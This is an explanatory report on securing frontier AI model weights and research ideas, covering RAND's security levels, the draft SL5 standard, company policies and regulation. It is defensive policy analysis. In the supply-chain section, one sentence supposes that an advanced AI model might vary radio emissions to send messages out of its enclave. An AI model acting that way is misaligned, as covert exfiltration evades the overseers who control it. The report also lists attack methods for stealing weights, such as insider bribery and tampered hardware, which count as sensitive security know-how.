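Cheaper measures could have stopped the April breach. Anthropic could have tied each account to an approved computer or a physical security key, and checked active users against the approved list every day. A contractor could still have lent out the computer or let friends watch the screen, but sharing would have been slower and easier to trace. With these measures, the engineer could also still work from the office, with the browser's current code and the colleagues who have to fix it.

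A secured room has a clearer advantage when the alternative is no access at all. While Anthropic holds back a new model because its filters aren't ready, a few vetted engineers could use the model in an existing secured facility and start finding flaws. They would lose less time to travel and review than to waiting for the public release.

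## How well weight security standards work

Weight security standards are meant to prevent theft of the model. Existing standards are detailed and give companies a sensible order for making improvements, but nobody has shown publicly that they would stop a determined intelligence service. RAND concluded in 2024 that companies could not yet reach its highest security level, and the leading ones are probably still two or three levels below it. Even a company that reached that level would need other measures to control what users did with the model.

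### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) set out RAND's security levels, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts from government, security firms and AI companies. It focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to use the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

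The experts helped identify 38 ways to steal weights. Some are familiar, such as guessing passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider control of the computer, and seizing the building by military force. Strong protection against one method does little against the rest. A company with excellent network security can still have its weights stolen if someone forgets a copy on a less secure server.

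RAND then asked how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the methods were probably beyond everyone except states. Each security level adds protections against one class, and includes everything from the levels below:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Largest operation in that class | Examples of added protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
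| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Storage of weights only on servers, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
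| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Insiders are in the same class as criminal groups because stopping them takes similar effort, although an insider may have no budget. SL4 includes confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in a computer's memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it.

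The upper levels also require several independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently had a 50% chance of stopping an attack, an attacker would get through two layers 25% of the time, four layers 6% and eight layers 0.4%. But real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch several off. If 5% of attacks could bypass every layer, the figures would rise to about 29%, 11% and 5%. With eight layers, nearly all the remaining risk would come from the shared weakness.

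The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 protections were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The levels are therefore more useful for comparing companies and finding gaps than for predicting whether a particular attack would succeed.

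### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described what SL5 should achieve, and the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, is working out how to build it. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, was published in March 2026. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI were among the contributors, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft is designed to defend against the largest attacker RAND described, an operation equivalent to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge. It covers only preparations that take a long time, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so a company that met every requirement would still need many ordinary controls before it could claim SL5.

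Everyone who works with a protected model uses a network with no outside connection. That network contains smaller *weight enclaves*, which hold the weights and the few programs that have to read them. Each enclave must be in a single building. A researcher who wants to train the model further writes the code on a workstation outside the enclave. The company tests the code and digitally signs it, and the enclave's chips run only signed code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because that would bypass the tests.

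Most researchers only need the model's answers, so they send requests through an API from the wider network. A cap on outgoing data keeps the weights from leaving by the same route. The wider network also has confined machines for experiments that AI models design and run themselves. Code on these machines doesn't need the full human review, which would badly slow automated research.

### Compared with putting every user in a SCIF

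A SCIF keeps strangers away from the computers inside, but it doesn't by itself stop an authorised user from copying files between them. The draft's main design choice is a second barrier between the users and the weights. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of trying to steal the weights. If all of them could reach the files, the company could expect one attempt every ten years. If only 20 could, it could expect an attempt by someone with access once every 500 years. The other 980 might still try to steal the weights, but they would first have to get past the enclave's defences.

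This second barrier also lets researchers work far from the data centre. An office in San Francisco could connect to an enclave in another state over encrypted lines. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that getting all the leading engineers to move to the desert would be extremely hard.

The researchers would still have to work in secured rooms built to an adapted version of the government's SCIF rules. The rooms have interlocking entrance doors and allow no wireless devices, and anyone without the draft's highest level of vetting needs a constant escort. The design greatly reduces the number of people who could easily steal the weights, but it spares few researchers the inconvenience of a SCIF. RAND's SL3 and SL4 are less disruptive because they protect the weights with restricted software and hardware without cutting the whole network off from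 the internet.

The draft forbids outside connections, so a company that followed it could not serve a protected model to ordinary customers. RAND had left an exception for models in public use, but warned that companies would need new devices to run them at SL5. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users under SL5. The draft is aimed mainly at models that do AI research inside the company, a use that Thiergart and colleagues expect to become more valuable than selling access.

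If Anthropic held Mythos to this standard, the security engineer from the browser example could use it only in one of the company's secured rooms. Strict enough weight security can therefore lead to facility-only use even if nobody meant to restrict customers. Anthropic decides which models need SL5 protection, so it could still sell weaker models online. But it would lose online sales of every model it protected at SL5, which gives it a reason to set a high threshold for requiring that protection.

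### Missing hardware, dates and cost

The draft depends on chips that companies can't yet buy. A server's main processor sends data and instructions to its AI chips, so attackers who take over that processor may be able to read the weights from the chips' memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to keep the main processor out of its memory, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but their memory isolation still relies on a secure area in the main processor. Commercial chipmakers also don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

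Even if a chip runs only signed code, an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, in an order that sends out pieces of the weights. A chip could prevent this by checking the order as well as the signatures, and researchers proposed such a design in 2024. Alternatively, the company could allow only larger blocks of code whose operations it has checked together. Chipmakers have to include the hardware features before they finalise a design, so a company that asks for them after the chips are on sale will wait years.

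The supply-chain rules require the company to inspect important parts for tampering, sometimes with X-rays, and to pass its security requirements on to its suppliers' suppliers. It should buy from several sources where it can. Each connection between sites needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The servers in an enclave need shielded cabinets that cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of about ten billion. Spies could read these signals, and an advanced AI model might vary them to send messages out.

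Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance line from the best-equipped states. They also don't know whether companies could still train one model across several sites, because the cap on outgoing data would force them to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. One speculative idea is to exchange updates on these drives once a day. If that proved too slow, a company would have to fit each training run into a single building.

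The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so the protection may come too late for the models it is meant for. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the project, says on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that such a delay is likely on the present course.

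The draft includes no cost estimate. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government first pay for small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and then build full-scale SL5 data centres for "tens of billions" of dollars. Much of that would probably pay for ordinary computing. At the $38,500 per kilowatt that Amazon plans to spend on government data centres, a one-gigawatt site would cost $38.5 billion. If SL5 added 10%, the extra cost would be almost $4 billion, not counting the cost of slower research. Nobody has published a figure for the real premium.

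### What the leading companies have reached

No independent body publishes security levels for AI companies, and none of the leading companies appears to have claimed SL5. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few might have some SL4 protections, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal judgement and is now 18 months old. Companies have since added protections but have also become more attractive targets.

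Anthropic has given the most detail about the attackers it plans for. Its policy in May 2025 required models that needed "ASL-3" safeguards to be highly protected against theft by non-state attackers (Anthropic). According to Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a major revision in February 2026 kept these safeguards and extended them to cover insiders. But the protections Anthropic described in August still weren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states. Its stated aim is therefore close to RAND's SL3 or slightly below it, because SL3 covers senior researchers who turn against their employer. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its systems. RAND lists hardware limits of this kind under SL4, but one such measure is not enough to reach that level.

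The same revision weakened the link between a model's abilities and the security Anthropic promises for it. The company had committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise it could fall behind and safety would suffer (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It also doubted that one company could protect itself against states. An unofficial guide, *responsible scaling policy v3*, says Anthropic cited RAND's finding that this was "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Zvi reports that the industry recommendations refer to SL4 and cover insiders up to and including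 the chief executive.

Other companies had promised less when Nevo reviewed their plans in 2025. Google DeepMind intended to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may have done more than it promised, or changed its plans since.

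Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 until at least January, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he might extend it if progress was too slow (Johnson). Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary access or tighten limits on outgoing data, but far too short to build secured rooms or obtain new chips, so the delay can't take Anthropic to SL5.

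### What laws and company policies require

California and the European Union both require large AI developers to plan for the security of their weights, but neither requires SL5. California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a company with less ambitious plans has fewer commitments it could break.

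The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and equipment that run them. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code requires them to specify which attackers they defend against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. These are roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop.

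Most of the frameworks are vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, so companies could already have written much better frameworks. The scores cover all kinds of catastrophic risk, not just weight theft, and predate Anthropic's 2026 revision. A company's actual security may also be better or worse than its framework promises.

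Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven sets of security rules in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then compared four approaches for AI:

| Approach | Who would take part | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | Every developer of high-risk models | High, with defences against states | High |
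| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Volunteers | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Low | Low |

The United States is closest to the last row, with California's publication rule added. Nevo gives two reasons why this approach probably won't produce SL5. An AI company would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, so it has too little reason to prevent one. Any company that paid for much stronger security alone would also fall behind its competitors, which is the same problem Anthropic raised when it revised its policy. A binding standard would solve the second problem among American companies, but foreign developers could still move faster. Requiring SL5 before suitable chips exist would also be premature. Regulators could require SL3 or parts of SL4 sooner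 and pay for the long preparations for SL5.

### Research ideas that leak without the weights

A company that protects its weights can still lose the ideas behind them. In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to *algorithmic insights*, the techniques that improve AI models or make them cheaper to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six attack methods to the earlier list, including looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing ideas out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from former employees. Experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems.

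Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately. A stolen idea takes longer to use, because the thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind in technique would need eight times as much computing to match a competitor. Stealing the missing ideas could remove most of that disadvantage.

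Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker:

| Level | Examples of protections it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring of important computers for intrusions |
| ISL2 | Sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it, and formal procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Labels for sensitive documents, formal compartments, no personal devices for AI research |
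| ISL4 | Air-gapped networks, encryption between compartments, soundproof rooms, remote work only from approved places |
| ISL5 | No remote work on protected ideas, and no staff who belong to more than one of the top compartments |

Companies can adopt the first two levels without much disruption. ISL4 and ISL5 would change daily work far more than the equivalent protection for weights, because researchers need to discuss ideas but rarely need to copy a model. Most experts who had worked in intelligence considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

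A company may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, if the company thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. This would keep its current model out of a rival state's hands but protect the techniques for building the next one much less. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about its chip designs. Limits on access to model weights would not have prevented that.

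### Misuse by people with permission

Securing the weights does not stop an authorised user from misusing the model. RAND's 2024 report excluded misuse of legitimate access from its scope, and even at SL5 a permitted user could ask for a working exploit. The hardware around an enclave limits how much text comes out but does not check whether that text is dangerous. The unauthorised users of Mythos Preview in April 2026 got in through a contractor's access, so stronger weight security would not have kept them out.

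Some SL5 measures would indirectly help prevent misuse. Vetting, searches and supervised rooms make it riskier for the browser engineer to take an exploit out of the facility, but only if the engineer has to work there. If customers connect from their own offices, the company also needs filters, identity checks and monitoring, however secure the weights are. Those controls don't work on a stolen copy, so the company still has to protect the weights.
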